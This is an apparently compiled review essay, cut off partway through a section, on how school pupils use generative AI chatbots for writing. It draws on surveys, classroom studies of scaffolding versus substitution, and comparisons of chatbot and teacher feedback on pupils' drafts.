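# Generative AI and Young Writers: Evidence, Design for Children, and Changes in School Writing Curricula

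## How children learn to write, and what a chatbot offers them

Generative AI is software that produces text, images and other content in reply to a request. Schoolchildren gained easy access to it when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A pupil can now paste in an essay question and get an essay back within seconds, or paste in their own essay and get comments on it. An adult who asks ChatGPT to tidy an email already knows how to write one, but young writers, meaning school pupils of about 6 to 18, are still learning, and they learn by writing the essays themselves.

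### Transcription and composition

Researchers divide writing into transcription and composition. Transcription is getting words onto the page through handwriting, typing, spelling and punctuation. Composition is deciding what to say and how to say it, which includes planning, forming sentences, organising them and revising. Competent adults form letters and spell words almost without noticing, while they think about the argument.

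For a beginner, composing a sentence and writing it down compete for working memory, which can hold and handle only a few pieces of information for a few seconds at a time. A seven-year-old might want to write that the dragon was frightened because it had never seen a bicycle. The child has to remember that sentence while working out how "frightened" begins, what to do about the silent letters in the middle, and whether the word will fit on the line. By the time the child finishes the word, they may have forgotten the part about the bicycle.

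This is the standard explanation of why early writing is so short and laborious. *Evolving AI capabilities and the school curriculum* (Fuster Rabella, 2025), a working paper for the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation that compares school systems), reports that when handwriting and spelling are not yet automatic, some children forget their ideas while writing them down, and some get so frustrated that they avoid writing and so get less practice.

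Two bodies of research support this explanation. When schools teach handwriting and spelling explicitly, pupils write more fluently and at greater length, and their texts also improve in ideas, coherence, vocabulary and sentence structure. When young pupils dictate a text instead of writing it by hand, they produce longer and better texts. The dictation result is more direct evidence, because dictating removes the load of handwriting and spelling without changing the child's ideas or vocabulary. But it applies only to the text a child produced that day, and gives no reason to think that a child who always dictated would learn to spell.

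Young children can start composing before they spell well, using drawings and invented spellings to build a story. Later, pupils write better when teachers show them explicitly how to plan, draft, judge and revise a text, and when they write in several genres for different readers. Many pupils get little of this teaching and practice. The education researcher Steve Graham reviewed 28 studies of classroom practice, most of them American, and found that some schools taught writing once a week or less. In the first years of school, handwriting and spelling left too little time for composition. Older pupils had a better balance of skills and composition but spent even less time on writing, and much of what they wrote was short answers and notes. In national tests in the United States, only about a quarter of pupils wrote well enough for the further study and work they were likely to face. Without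 a chatbot, then, many pupils would probably get very little help with their writing.

### The writer and the community

Graham's 2018 writer(s)-within-community model of writing covers more than transcription and composition. As Fuster Rabella summarises it, one half of the model is social. People write inside communities, such as a language class or an online writing group, and each community has its own purposes, members (writers, readers, collaborators, mentors), tools, habits and history. Outside forces, such as government rules on how to teach writing, also influence these communities.

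The other half describes the individual writer. Long-term memory supplies knowledge of spelling, genres and the subject, along with beliefs about oneself as a writer. Control mechanisms (attention, working memory and the ability to set goals and monitor progress) direct the work. Emotions and physical states such as anxiety, pride or tiredness help or hinder it. The writer produces the text through five processes: forming a picture of the task, finding ideas, turning the ideas into sentences, getting the sentences onto the page, and rethinking the draft. The fourth is transcription, and the other four make up composition.

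Fuster Rabella lists generative AI among the tools in this model, alongside paper, pencils and word processors. The label is accurate but understates what a chatbot can do. A pencil serves one of the five production processes, while a chatbot can carry out some version of all five. It can also do some of what the community's members do, such as reacting to a draft as a reader would or suggesting a next step as a mentor would.

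### What a chatbot is

A large language model (LLM) is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly, one word or fragment of a word at a time. They then train it on examples of good replies and on people's ratings of replies so that it answers requests. A chatbot is a conversational product built around such a model. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is meant for all kinds of users and tasks.

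A chatbot's operator usually gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the pupil does not write. The operator might specify that the user is eleven years old, that replies should be short, and that the model should ask a question before it offers a sentence. The same LLM with a different system prompt can behave like a different product. Many chatbots that companies offer to schools are general LLMs with a system prompt like this, plus content filters and privacy terms.

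The system prompt matters because the model has only that and the current conversation to work from, unless the product also passes along details from the user's account or earlier conversations. A request for "a paragraph about volcanoes" could come from a nine-year-old or a geology lecturer.

### Beyond the spell checker

Pupils had digital help with writing long before 2022. Word processors flagged misspelled words and doubtful grammar, and later programs such as Grammarly and DeepL added style suggestions and translation. Fuster Rabella reports that such tools improved pupils' writing skills when teachers built them into lessons. All of them, however, needed the writer to write something first. A spell checker can help only a child who already spells well enough to come close to the right word. A chatbot can supply the word to a child who types "person who studies rocks", and it can also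 write a sentence, a paragraph or the whole report.

Fuster Rabella's list of functions, which follows earlier work by Mark Warschauer and colleagues, covers every stage of a text:

| Stage | What a pupil can get from a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Ideas | Possible topics; brainstorming through conversation; information on the subject, with a summary |
| Outline | A plan for the text; suggestions for sources |
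| Drafting | Sentence starters and templates; a translation or clearer wording of a sentence; a complete story, essay or report |
| Correction | Proofreading with reasons; explanations of words and grammar; an analysis of the pupil's mistakes |
| Rewriting | The same text in another genre, tone or level of difficulty; a paraphrase or summary |
| Comment | Advice on content, organisation and clarity, with explanations; answers to the pupil's own questions |

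A spell checker covers part of one row and leaves the thinking to the child, but a chatbot may take over some of that thinking. An invented classroom project in Fuster Rabella's paper shows the difference. Pupils in grades 4 to 6 (roughly 9 to 12 years old) write stories about robots. In the version without AI, they discuss what a robot might do, draw diagrams with written descriptions, and use these to draft the story. In the version with AI, they get the tool's feedback on their first ideas, instruct it to produce the diagrams and descriptions, and outline the story from those. The pupils in the second version no longer write the descriptions themselves, which may or may not be a loss, depending on what the descriptions were for.

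### How many pupils use AI, and for what

The newest American figures come from *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter*, which the non-profit Common Sense Media published in August 2026. Of 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 interviewed in April and May, 70% said they use AI for schoolwork. This covers all subjects, so it is an upper limit on use for writing assignments. Among the users, 45% get ideas for how to start, 43% check an answer they have finished, and 40% ask for feedback on an answer they wrote first. In addition, 35% take an answer from AI and improve it, 31% reword one to sound like themselves, and 25% (about 17% of all the teenagers surveyed) hand one in as it is. These groups overlap because respondents could choose several options.

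Of the pupils who use AI for schoolwork, 68% use multi-purpose tools made for the general public, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A reading or writing assistant such as Grammarly is used by 41%, and only 14% use a tutoring program such as Khanmigo.

Other surveys give lower totals, partly because their questions differ. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 about chatbots in the autumn of 2025, and 54% had used one for schoolwork (The Star, *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds*, 2026). Half a year later, Common Sense Media asked about "AI tools", a wider category that includes Grammarly. Ireland's figure is much lower, at about one in five, though that survey included children as young as ten (The Irish Times, *One in five Irish children and teens use AI for schoolwork*, 2026). These figures are not precise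 enough to rank countries.

Britain has the longest series of surveys on this. The National Literacy Trust, a charity, surveys pupils every winter, and in its 2026 *Annual Literacy Survey* 79.0% of those aged 13 to 18 said they used generative AI, with 59.5% using it at least weekly. The steepest rise came earlier, from 37.1% in early 2023 to 77.1% a year later (Picton and Clark, 2024, *Children and young people's use of generative AI to support literacy*). These figures understate the change because they cover only pupils who had heard of the technology, and in 2023 just 20.0% had heard of ChatGPT. Across the whole age group, use rose from roughly 7% to roughly 71%.

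The Trust's figure then fell to 66.5% in 2025 before it recovered. Schools volunteer for the survey, so part of that dip may reflect which schools took part. The polling company Survation, which weighted its sample to match British teenagers as a whole, found a lower level of use. *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) reports that, of 2,087 people aged 13 to 18 surveyed in July, 60% currently use generative AI and 51% have used it for homework or coursework, up from 29% in 2023.

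Children start using AI early, and use rises with age. For *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March. It found that 58% of those aged 9 to 12 had used chatbots, compared with 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. Use of writing assistants rose more steeply across the same age groups, from 18% to 37% to 55%. About 60% of all the 9- to 12-year-olds had used AI for schoolwork at least once, though few did so daily. Among children who use AI, those who find essays hard are somewhat more likely to use it for schoolwork every week (53% against 46%).

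There is almost no evidence on how children under eight use chatbots. The Trust asked only pupils aged eight and over about AI in 2024, and Common Sense Media surveyed children only from age nine. These surveys leave out six- and seven-year-olds, for whom transcription takes up most of working memory.

In *Young people's use of generative AI to support literacy in 2025*, Picton, Clark and Bonafede (2025) give the most detailed breakdown for writing. They asked pupils aged 13 to 18 who used generative AI at least once a month how it helped them write.

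| Use of AI for writing, early 2025 | All, 13 to 18 | 13 to 16 | 16 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find better words | 39.5% | 38.6% | 46.7% |
| Write answers to homework questions | 35.2% | 35.5% | 33.1% |
| Check spelling, punctuation and grammar | 32.4% | 32.0% | 35.7% |
| Get feedback on how to improve | 20.7% | 19.3% | 32.2% |
| Turn their own ideas into a story | 19.3% | 20.3% | 10.8% |
| Brainstorm or outline | 17.0% | 15.9% | 25.7% |
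| Get help with characters, plot or dialogue | 15.1% | 15.6% | 10.7% |

A further 24.5% did not use AI for writing at all. The three most common uses are finding words, checking spelling and having AI write homework answers. A thesaurus and a word processor could already do the first two. Older pupils are far more likely than younger ones to ask for feedback or help with a plan, but almost as likely to have AI write their answers.

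The age gap is wider for copying. Of the 13- to 16-year-olds, 26.8% agreed that they usually just copy what AI gives them for homework, against 10.0% of those aged 16 to 18. Older teenagers may copy less, or they may be less willing to admit it. Picton and Clark raised the second possibility about a similar gap the year before. Most pupils (65.5%) still agreed that learning to write is important even when there is AI. Only 15.5% felt more independent when they used AI for reading or writing.

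### What "suitable" can mean

Teachers are divided about AI, and many have mixed views themselves. In a 2025 survey of 2,908 British teachers, reported in the National Literacy Trust's *Young people and teachers' use of generative AI to support literacy* (2025), 65.2% agreed that AI could model good writing and 43.1% expected it to harm young people's writing skills. These views are compatible, because a program may write well without making the child who uses it a better writer. The question of whether AI is suitable for young writers combines at least three questions that need different evidence.

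One question is whether a chatbot's help teaches the child to write. Homework done with a chatbot cannot answer this, because the quality of the text may come from the program. The evidence has to come from writing that the pupil does later without AI.

Another question is whether the product suits a child. The evidence for this comes from the product itself, including how long and difficult its replies are, which topics it allows, how it handles a child's data, and which users it was designed for. Some platforms advise against unsupervised use by children under 13, yet Picton and Clark found that 75.3% of pupils aged 8 to 13 said they had used generative AI in 2024.

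Chatbots may also make it harder for schools to see what a child can do. Teachers have long treated an essay written at home as a sample of the pupil's ability, and they use it to help decide what to teach next. If a quarter of the pupils who use AI for schoolwork sometimes hand in its answers unchanged, these essays become unreliable evidence even for pupils who write their own, because the teacher cannot be sure which ones to trust.

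A tool can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A chatbot that asks a twelve-year-old patient, well-judged questions about a draft may teach the child a good deal and still leave the teacher unsure which sentences the child wrote. An essay written by hand under supervision gives the teacher a reliable sample of the child's own writing, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot at home is any good for the child.

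## Helping a child write and writing for the child

Whether a chatbot helps a child learn to write depends partly on which parts of the work it takes over. Education researchers use "scaffolding" to mean help that lets a learner do a task just beyond their reach, and that the helper withdraws as the learner improves. In substitution, the tool does the part of the task that the pupil was meant to learn. Asking a child "who is telling this story?" is scaffolding and handing them a finished essay is substitution, but much of what a chatbot offers falls in between.

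### What a tutor does

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) introduced the term "scaffolding" in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, a study of how a tutor helped children aged three to five build a pyramid out of wooden blocks. The tutor handled the steps that were still too hard, so that the child could concentrate on the ones within reach and finish something "beyond his unassisted efforts". The paper lists six things a tutor does, illustrated below with an imagined nine-year-old who is writing to the town council to ask for a skate park.

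| Function | What the tutor does | In the skate park letter |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Gets the child interested in the task | Asks who in the class would use the park |
| Reducing degrees of freedom | Cuts the task down to a manageable size | Asks for one reason at a time and leaves spelling for later |
| Direction maintenance | Keeps the child working towards the goal | Brings the child back to the request when the letter turns into a story about a fall |
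| Marking critical features | Points out the gap between the child's attempt and a good one | Notices that the letter never mentions where the park should go |
| Frustration control | Makes mistakes less upsetting | Lets the child try things out on rough paper |
| Demonstration | Shows how to do part of the task | Reads out another class's letter about a library |

Demonstration is the only one of the six that requires the tutor to write anything. Wood and colleagues also argued that learners must understand what a good solution looks like before they can produce one, so a model letter is of little use to a child who cannot yet see what makes it good.

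Later definitions of scaffolding, which Sørhaug (2026) reviews in *Prompting for Scaffolding*, stress that a tutor should gradually hand over responsibility to the child. To do this, the tutor has to notice what the child can now manage alone. The evidence that the education researcher Brian Belland reviewed in 2013 suggested that computer-based scaffolding did not work without a teacher's support, mainly because the programs could not judge this.

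Substitution can look like scaffolding because a scaffold also does part of the task for the child. They differ in which part the helper does and whether the child later takes it over. Which part the child needs to do depends on the lesson. A twelve-year-old who is learning to build an argument loses very little by asking a chatbot to spell "government", but if the same pupil asks for three arguments, the chatbot has done the exercise. In a spelling lesson, the pupil would lose very little by asking for the arguments but would need to do the spelling.

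### Sample paragraphs, sentence starters and rewritten sentences

Teachers have long given pupils model texts to take apart, so a sample paragraph can be a scaffold, though much depends on its topic. A pupil writing about *The Hunger Games* can learn how a conclusion works from an essay on another film, but cannot hand that conclusion in. A conclusion written for the pupil's own essay shows the same technique but can be pasted straight in. A teacher could still use it as a scaffold by asking the class to label what each sentence does, put the text away and write their own.

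A sentence starter such as "One reason people disagree is" helps a child begin and leaves the idea to the child. *When Scaffolding Breaks* (2025), a study of second-language classes, counts model texts and sentence starters as scaffolding only if the teacher gradually removes them. A ten-year-old who still waits for the starter at the end of the school year has not learned to begin a sentence. A longer starter can supply the idea as well as the grammar, as in "One reason people disagree is that dialects are part of who we are."

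A rewritten sentence is the hardest of these to classify as helping the child write or writing for the child. Suppose a child writes "The dog was scared and it was dark and it ran", and the chatbot returns "Frightened by the dark, the dog bolted." This hardly matters in a lesson on plot, but in a lesson on building sentences the chatbot has done the child's work, unless the child compares the two versions and works out what changed and why. In that case the rewrite serves the same purpose as a tutor marking critical features. But the child doesn't have to make the comparison, and accepting the rewrite takes much less effort.

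In all three cases, it helps to ask whether the pupil, after getting the help, still has to do what the lesson is teaching.

### What Norwegian pupils asked for

Sørhaug, a researcher at the University of Agder in Norway, studied what pupils ask chatbots for. Between November 2023 and December 2024 he collected the chatbot conversations of 108 pupils in 10 classes, in grades 6 to 13 (roughly ages 11 to 18). The pupils used chatbots provided by their schools while writing individually in Norwegian lessons. The assignments included a fantasy story, an analysis of a dystopian film, an essay on the Enlightenment and a text about customer service in a car repair workshop. Most classes had little or no experience with these chatbots and got only a short introduction.

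The pupils sent 1,148 messages. Sørhaug removed 207 that were unrelated to the assignment or contained no instruction, such as greetings and nonsense. He removed another 46 that the pupils had not composed themselves, which were either opening prompts someone had supplied or pasted copies of the assignment. Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, labeled the remaining 895 prompts. Sørhaug then checked the labels and changed 343 of them.

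He ended up with six categories. Requests for information, including requests for ideas, made up 38% of the prompts, and requests for new or rewritten text made up 22%. Help with structure and feedback on the pupil's own text each made up 13%, follow-up clarifications 8%, and requests for examples 6%. The table gives the shares at each school level, calculated from the paper's counts because the percentages in its text for lower secondary pupils add up to 120.

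| Request | Elementary (20 pupils, 128 prompts) | Lower secondary (69 pupils, 532 prompts) | Upper secondary (19 pupils, 235 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 57.0% | 40.2% | 23.8% |
| New or rewritten text | 12.5% | 19.0% | 34.5% |
| Help with structure | 10.9% | 16.5% | 6.0% |
| Feedback on own text | 0% | 12.0% | 21.7% |
| Clarification | 18.0% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| An example | 1.6% | 5.8% | 8.1% |

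None of the elementary pupils asked for feedback, probably the request teachers would most like to see. The oldest pupils asked for text more often than for anything else, about four times each on average, while the elementary pupils did so less than once each. This somewhat surprised Sørhaug, who might have expected older pupils to be more wary of anything that looks like cheating. He suggests that their harder assignments explain part of the difference. The older pupils' chatbot also had different standing instructions. The National Literacy Trust's 2025 survey of British teenagers also found that requests for feedback rose with age, but it found no rise in pupils having AI write their homework answers. The Norwegian study included only 19 upper secondary pupils, from three classes, so its pattern may have as much to do with those classes as with age.

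The count of requests for text may also be too low. A pupil who pastes in the whole assignment is often asking the chatbot to do it, and those messages are among the 46 that Sørhaug left out.

The categories do not correspond exactly to scaffolding and substitution. "Can you give me ideas for a story?" counts as an information request, but in a lesson on writing fiction, finding the idea may be the hardest thing the pupil has to learn.

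### What the chatbots sent back

That request came from a pupil in grade 8 (about 13 years old) who had to write a short story. The chatbot suggested a story called "Shadowland", about a twelve-year-old girl with long brown hair who finds a mysterious book in the attic and travels to a magical land. The pupil then asked for another suggestion without too much text, "just a little about the beginning of the story". The second suggestion, "The Magic Amulet", was about a ten-year-old boy with short blond hair and blue eyes who finds a chest of ancient objects, also in an attic.

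Sørhaug objects that the chatbot wrote an actual beginning when the pupil had asked only for a little about the beginning. The pupil's wording is ambiguous, and someone else might think the chatbot did roughly as asked. The bigger problem is that its two answers had each specified who the story was about, what they found and where, though the pupil's earlier request for characters accounts for some of this detail. The pupil may have discarded all of it and written something quite different, but Sørhaug analysed only the conversations, not the finished stories.

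In the second conversation, a pupil in grade 10 (about 15) was writing an analysis of the film *Divergent* and asked the chatbot what to include in the conclusion. It replied with a numbered list that advised summarising the main points, repeating the findings, adding some personal reflections and ending on a strong sentence. A teacher might give the same kind of help, and the pupil still had to write the conclusion. The pupil then asked for a sample text, and the chatbot wrote a conclusion about *Divergent* that included a point about the pressure on young people to fit in. Because the sample was about the pupil's own film, it could be copied straight into the essay, whereas a conclusion about another film would have served as a model.

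A similar reply seems to have changed what an upper secondary pupil asked for. The pupil asked for an example of how to introduce an essay contrasting the Baroque and the Enlightenment, got a complete introduction on that subject, and then asked for a second paragraph. Sørhaug thinks the pupil would probably have gone on differently if the chatbot had given general advice and some encouragement to write, as a teacher would. But the pupil may have wanted the whole essay from the start.

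Even the chatbot's feedback came with replacement text. When a pupil asked whether an introduction about youth language needed anything more, the chatbot offered praise and four suggestions. One was to add a definition, which the chatbot supplied.

Sørhaug reports that this happened often, but he counted only what pupils requested. His evidence on the chatbots' replies is a handful of conversations he chose as typical. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, which are now old models, and a current one would probably be better at following a request to keep it short. He also helped plan some of the lessons and did not measure what the pupils learned. Still, his account of how the chatbots behaved is plausible, because developers train general chatbots to satisfy requests, and finished text usually does.

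### Older pupils with ChatGPT

In *How do students use ChatGPT as a writing support?*, Sarah Levine of Stanford University and her colleagues reached the more hopeful conclusion that pupils can use ChatGPT without skipping planning, drafting or reviewing. They studied screen recordings of American high school pupils writing arguments. While planning and drafting, the pupils mostly asked ChatGPT for ideas and then built their own arguments on them. While reviewing, they used it much as they would use Grammarly.

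Pupils in the pilot at a San Francisco high school in 2023 found ChatGPT's prose "too perfect" or "like a robot", according to The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet. One team asked ChatGPT to edit their work, saw that it had removed all their jokes, and put them back. For Levine, the main lesson of the pilot was that pupils could hear what was distinctive about their own writing by comparing it with a blander version. This is also a good example of a rewrite that works as scaffolding.

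That team may not have been typical. Brynildsen (2026), in *Who – or what – is writing now?*, summarises the published study differently, saying that pupils rarely copied ChatGPT's wording while planning and drafting but mostly accepted its edits without judging them. She also places the study in an after-school session, whereas The Hechinger Report describes an English class. Pupils may behave differently when their writing is graded.

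Brynildsen filmed ten Norwegian 16-year-olds as they wrote essays in ordinary lessons in November 2024. Some deliberately chose pieces of generated text and reworked them. Others had the chatbot write for them and then made the result sound more human. All ten came from two classes that had followed the same teaching plan, so access to a chatbot evidently didn't determine how they used it.

### Children under 13

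The European AILIT project was designed for younger writers, aged about 8 to 11. Universities and schools from Norway, Ireland, Catalonia, the Netherlands and Portugal built a platform where children write for readers their own age abroad. *AI, Engagement, and Children's Writing* (Burke, Bakken and Kennedy, 2024) describes how an imaginary 11-year-old in Dublin would use it to write about a genius talking horse. Short videos and graphics made by the project teach her to develop a character. If she gets stuck, she can click a button for ideas on how to start or what might happen next. The platform translates her finished story so that a 12-year-old in Norway can read it.

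The team worried early on that children who used the AI help too much might write less and think less about their writing, and that seems to have happened. Sørhaug, citing Bakken, Burke and colleagues (2025) in *Cultivating Global Writers*, reports that pupils felt more motivated and benefited most in the early stages of writing, where the project had put the generative AI. But many teachers saw the system do a substantial part of the writing, which left the children fewer chances to write.

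Sørhaug advises schools to limit chatbots like the ones he studied to certain stages, such as finding ideas or asking general questions about structure. AILIT counts against this advice, because it used generative AI largely at the ideas stage and the teachers still found that it took over. For a young child, the idea and the first few sentences may be most of the story.

Other researchers have tried giving children less help. *Enhancing Elementary Students' Writing Habits with Generative AI* (Liao, 2026) reports on 32 pupils in Taiwan, in grades 3 to 5 (about 9 to 12 years old), who kept diaries by hand. After four weeks without AI, they could photograph an entry and consult a chatbot that offered no more than three suggestions at a time. Their teachers encouraged them to try coming up with ideas themselves or to talk to classmates first. Over the next twelve weeks, the average entry grew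 from 326 to 381 words, and the average number of ideas per entry rose from 3.5 to 4.1.

Liao acknowledges that without a comparison group, the chatbot's effect cannot be separated from that of three more months of diary writing. The abstract also mentions more frequent writing, but the pupils wrote fewer entries per week in the last twelve weeks (110 in total) than in the first four (46 in total). Even so, this arrangement left the children a lot to do, since they chose their own topics and had to write every word by hand.

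*Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of creating stories, a traditional storyboard and an AI tool. Forty children aged 7 to 12 used both. With the AI tool, the child planned the characters, scenes and emotional course of the story, then composed six paragraphs. For each paragraph, the child picked one of several keywords the AI proposed, and the AI drew a comic-style picture once the paragraph was complete.

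With the tool, the gap in quality between weaker and stronger storytellers shrank by 83.5%. Weaker storytellers improved considerably in creativity and richness, but part of the narrowing came from stronger storytellers doing worse on some measures than they did without the tool. Coherence and narrative structure still depended mostly on the child's existing skill. A keyword therefore seems to help children who don't know what comes next and may hinder those who do. The study measured only the stories made during the sessions.

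In a Norwegian study from 2025, fifth-graders (about 10 years old) wrote stories with a chatbot called Sokrates, which asked guiding questions. The questions led some children to write richer descriptions. With others, the chatbot began to steer the story by adding characters and events they had not planned. One child objected, "It is my story, not yours!", but another might have carried on with the new character.

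### Better prompts or better products

Sørhaug recommends that schools teach pupils to steer a chatbot towards giving guidance, and that developers build chatbots that put support ahead of producing text.

One of his own conversations suggests what such teaching might achieve. A pupil in grade 10 asked the chatbot to help combine some short paragraphs, got a rewritten version and asked, "What changes have you made?" The chatbot then listed them. Any pupil could learn to ask this, and it turns a rewrite into something they can examine, but very few of the 108 did anything like it. They had hardly any training, so the study doesn't show how pupils would do with more. A study of American undergraduates by Anson and Cole (2026), in *Empirical Studies of Writing and Generative AI*, gives some reason for optimism. In the writing courses they describe, students could use AI-generated text, with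 support, and half of the 50 students included none. These students were adults, though, and may have been unusual, since they had chosen experimental courses.

Relying on better prompts has a serious weakness for younger writers. In another study that Anson and Cole describe, ChatGPT improved the readability of business letters and emails about as much as professional editors did when the prompt specified a reading level. When the prompt asked only for a reader-friendly text, ChatGPT made factual errors. Anson and Cole conclude that writers need to understand audience, purpose and genre before they can write good prompts or judge the results. Young writers are still learning these things. A ten-year-old who could type "ask me why my character ran away, but don't suggest a reason" would already know a lot about writing stories. Several of the Norwegian pupils asked for guidance and got finished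 text anyway. Prompting also relies on the child to turn down help that would get the homework done sooner.

A chatbot can be designed not to write for children, so that the decision isn't left to them. In *When AI only asks*, Westbye, Eriksen and Blikstad-Balas (2026) had 17 Norwegian lower secondary pupils (about 13 to 16 years old) prepare a text about their home town with a chatbot that asked one question at a time and would not write anything for them. Questions about memories, or about what a place looked or sounded like, often drew out more detail, while questions asking for reflection worked mainly when the pupil already had such detail to reflect on. Some pupils kept describing, others steered the chatbot towards what they wanted to discuss, and others gave minimal answers or resisted. The researchers studied these conversations but not the texts that followed.

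A tool that does not write for pupils avoids the most obvious way of replacing their work, but it does not ensure that they learn. Westbye and colleagues cite an experiment in which secondary pupils interacted more with a tutor that taught by asking questions than with one that helped directly. The pupils tended to find the questioning tutor less helpful, and many were frustrated that it would not give answers. It produced no measurable gain in learning. The Sokrates study also shows that a question can contain a plot suggestion. A new Norwegian project is working on this problem with fifth- and sixth-graders until 2029. According to the University of Stavanger's *Can AI support students' development in early writing instruction?*, its chatbot will at first only ask questions about the pupil's text. Later, the developers want it to recognise what is already good in the text and base its questions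 on that.

For children under 13, better chatbot design seems more promising than training in prompting, because it doesn't depend on skills they are still acquiring. But it works only while they use the product their teacher has chosen. Most American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork use general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and schools can't prevent those tools from writing essays. Older pupils therefore need to learn to ask a chatbot for less help than it would give. The case for either approach rests on small studies of how pupils behave, none of which compared pupils trained in prompting with pupils given a restricted chatbot.

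Neither remedy addresses when to withdraw help. Liao's chatbot could offer three suggestions in the last week, as in the first, and there is no sign in Sørhaug's conversations that the chatbots did less as a pupil became more capable. For now, a teacher has to decide when a child should try without the help.

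## AI feedback compared with a teacher's

Asking a chatbot to comment on a draft leaves more of the work to a child than asking it for ideas or sentences, because the child has to write the draft first. Formative feedback consists of comments meant to improve the pupil's next draft or text, rather than a grade. A school could therefore forbid AI grading and still let pupils get comments from a chatbot.

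Comments can focus on ideas, organisation or grammar, among other things. They also differ in directness, which is whether they give the correction or only hint at it, in whether they are right about the text, and in whether they suit the pupil's level. Advice to answer a counterargument may be sound for most school essays, but it is no use to a pupil whose essay has no clear claim yet.

### One paragraph and two kinds of comment

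Suppose a ten-year-old writes: "Last summer we went to the beach. My brother run into the sea and a wave taked his shoe. We looked for it for ages. Then we had chips and went home." A teacher or a chatbot could comment on it directly or with hints.

| Part of the text | Direct comment | Hint | What the hint leaves to the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| "run" | Change "run" to "ran". | This happened last summer. Which verb sounds as if it is happening now? | Finding the verb and changing its tense |
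| "taked" | Change "taked" to "took". | "Take" is an unusual verb. What does it turn into in the past? | Remembering "took" |
| The ending | Add "He hopped to the car in one wet sock." | How did your brother get home with one shoe? | Deciding what to tell and writing it |

A child who follows the direct comments copies out two words and a sentence and improves the paragraph within a minute. Using the hints takes longer and may not improve it.

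Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production*, review research on when to give learners hints and when to give direct corrections. Hints seem to work better for errors that break a general rule, and direct corrections for errors specific to a word or phrase. In one study they cite, teachers directly corrected 65.3% of the word- or phrase-specific errors but 36.7% of the rule-based ones.

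By that standard, a hint is better for "run", because a child who learns to check that a story stays in the past can do the same in the next story. A child who writes "taked" has already applied a rule that doesn't hold for this verb, and if they don't know "took", it is quicker to tell them. The direct comment on the ending makes up an event in the child's holiday, so it isn't really a correction.

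### Scores for secondary and primary pupils

*Comparing the Quality of Human and ChatGPT Feedback on Students’ Writing* (Steiss, Tate and colleagues, 2024) is an early and much-cited comparison, made in ChatGPT's first year. It used 200 history essays by Californian pupils in grades 6 to 12 (about 11 to 18 years old), who had read four sources and explained why the Montgomery bus boycott or the Delano grape strike succeeded. Sixteen experienced evaluators, most with over 15 years of teaching writing, commented on the essays after three hours of training, spending 20 to 25 minutes on each. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the same essays, the assignment and the sources, and asked for two or three specific suggestions in a friendly tone. Trained raters scored both sets of comments from 1 to 5.

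| Quality of the comments | Evaluators | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to the criteria for this kind of essay | 3.40 | 3.64 |
| Gives clear directions for improvement | 3.65 | 3.27 |
| Is accurate | 4.55 | 4.00 |
| Picks out what the pupil most needs next | 3.92 | 3.09 |
| Has a supportive tone | 4.28 | 4.02 |

The gap between the evaluators and GPT-3.5 was widest in choosing the right priority for feedback, especially on the weakest essays, where the evaluators scored 4.44 and GPT-3.5 scored 2.98. On the best essays, the model's accuracy score fell to 3.31, against 4.41 for the evaluators. GPT-3.5 gave no feedback on two essays shorter than a sentence, so the researchers dropped them from the comparison. Feedback scores did not differ significantly between native speakers and pupils still learning English.

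One pupil wrote that the Montgomery bus boycott worked because Rosa Parks started giving out flyers. The human evaluator told the pupil to check the source, because Jo Ann Robinson and her students had probably handed them out. ChatGPT, which had the same source, asked the pupil to explain what was on the flyers. Following that advice would have added detail to the mistake without correcting it.

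The raters could usually tell which comments came from ChatGPT, so their opinion of AI may have affected the scores. The evaluators were also better prepared than most teachers. History teachers in the wider project said they had no training in commenting on writing, and many said they would not have had the time. GPT-3.5 might have done better in a comparison with ordinary teachers who were short of time.

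*Boundary Conditions for LLM-Generated Feedback in Primary Writing* (Zhang, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison for primary pupils. It used 56 stories and persuasive texts by Australian Year 5 pupils (about 10 or 11 years old), collected from an online tutoring company along with its tutors' comments. GPT-4 Turbo commented on the same drafts, following a template modelled on the tutors' own. English specialists then rated both sets of comments without knowing which set came from the tutors.

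The tutors scored slightly higher on all six measures. The gap ranged from 0.07 points for clarity to 0.43 for helpfulness (3.14 against 2.71), and no difference was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the six comparisons. Neither source did especially well, with the tutors averaging 2.96 and GPT-4 Turbo 2.70 for overall effectiveness on a scale where 3 is the midpoint. The specialists' written remarks show more of a difference than the scores do.

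| What the specialists noted | GPT-4 Turbo | Tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, accessible language | 16 | 5 |
| Accurate but too advanced or dense | 1 | 9 |
| Generic, with no examples from the text | 12 | 24 |
| Missed key issues or covered only technical points | 10 | 3 |
| Specific but wrong | 9 | 1 |

The last row matters most for a ten-year-old. In one case the feedback criticised capital letters that the child had used correctly. A vague comment wastes a little of the child's time, but a wrong comment about a particular sentence can mislead the child, because it looks like careful reading and few children this age could tell that it was mistaken. Both studies used models that OpenAI has since replaced, and a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

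### The habits of AI comments

Accuracy may improve with each new model, but a more accurate chatbot may still comment on the wrong things or give a correction it should hold back. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) examined this choice by sorting teachers' comments on American first-year university essays into seven types and having six LLMs comment on the same paragraphs. The models received the full essay, the assignment, the marking criteria, the draft stage and any earlier comments.

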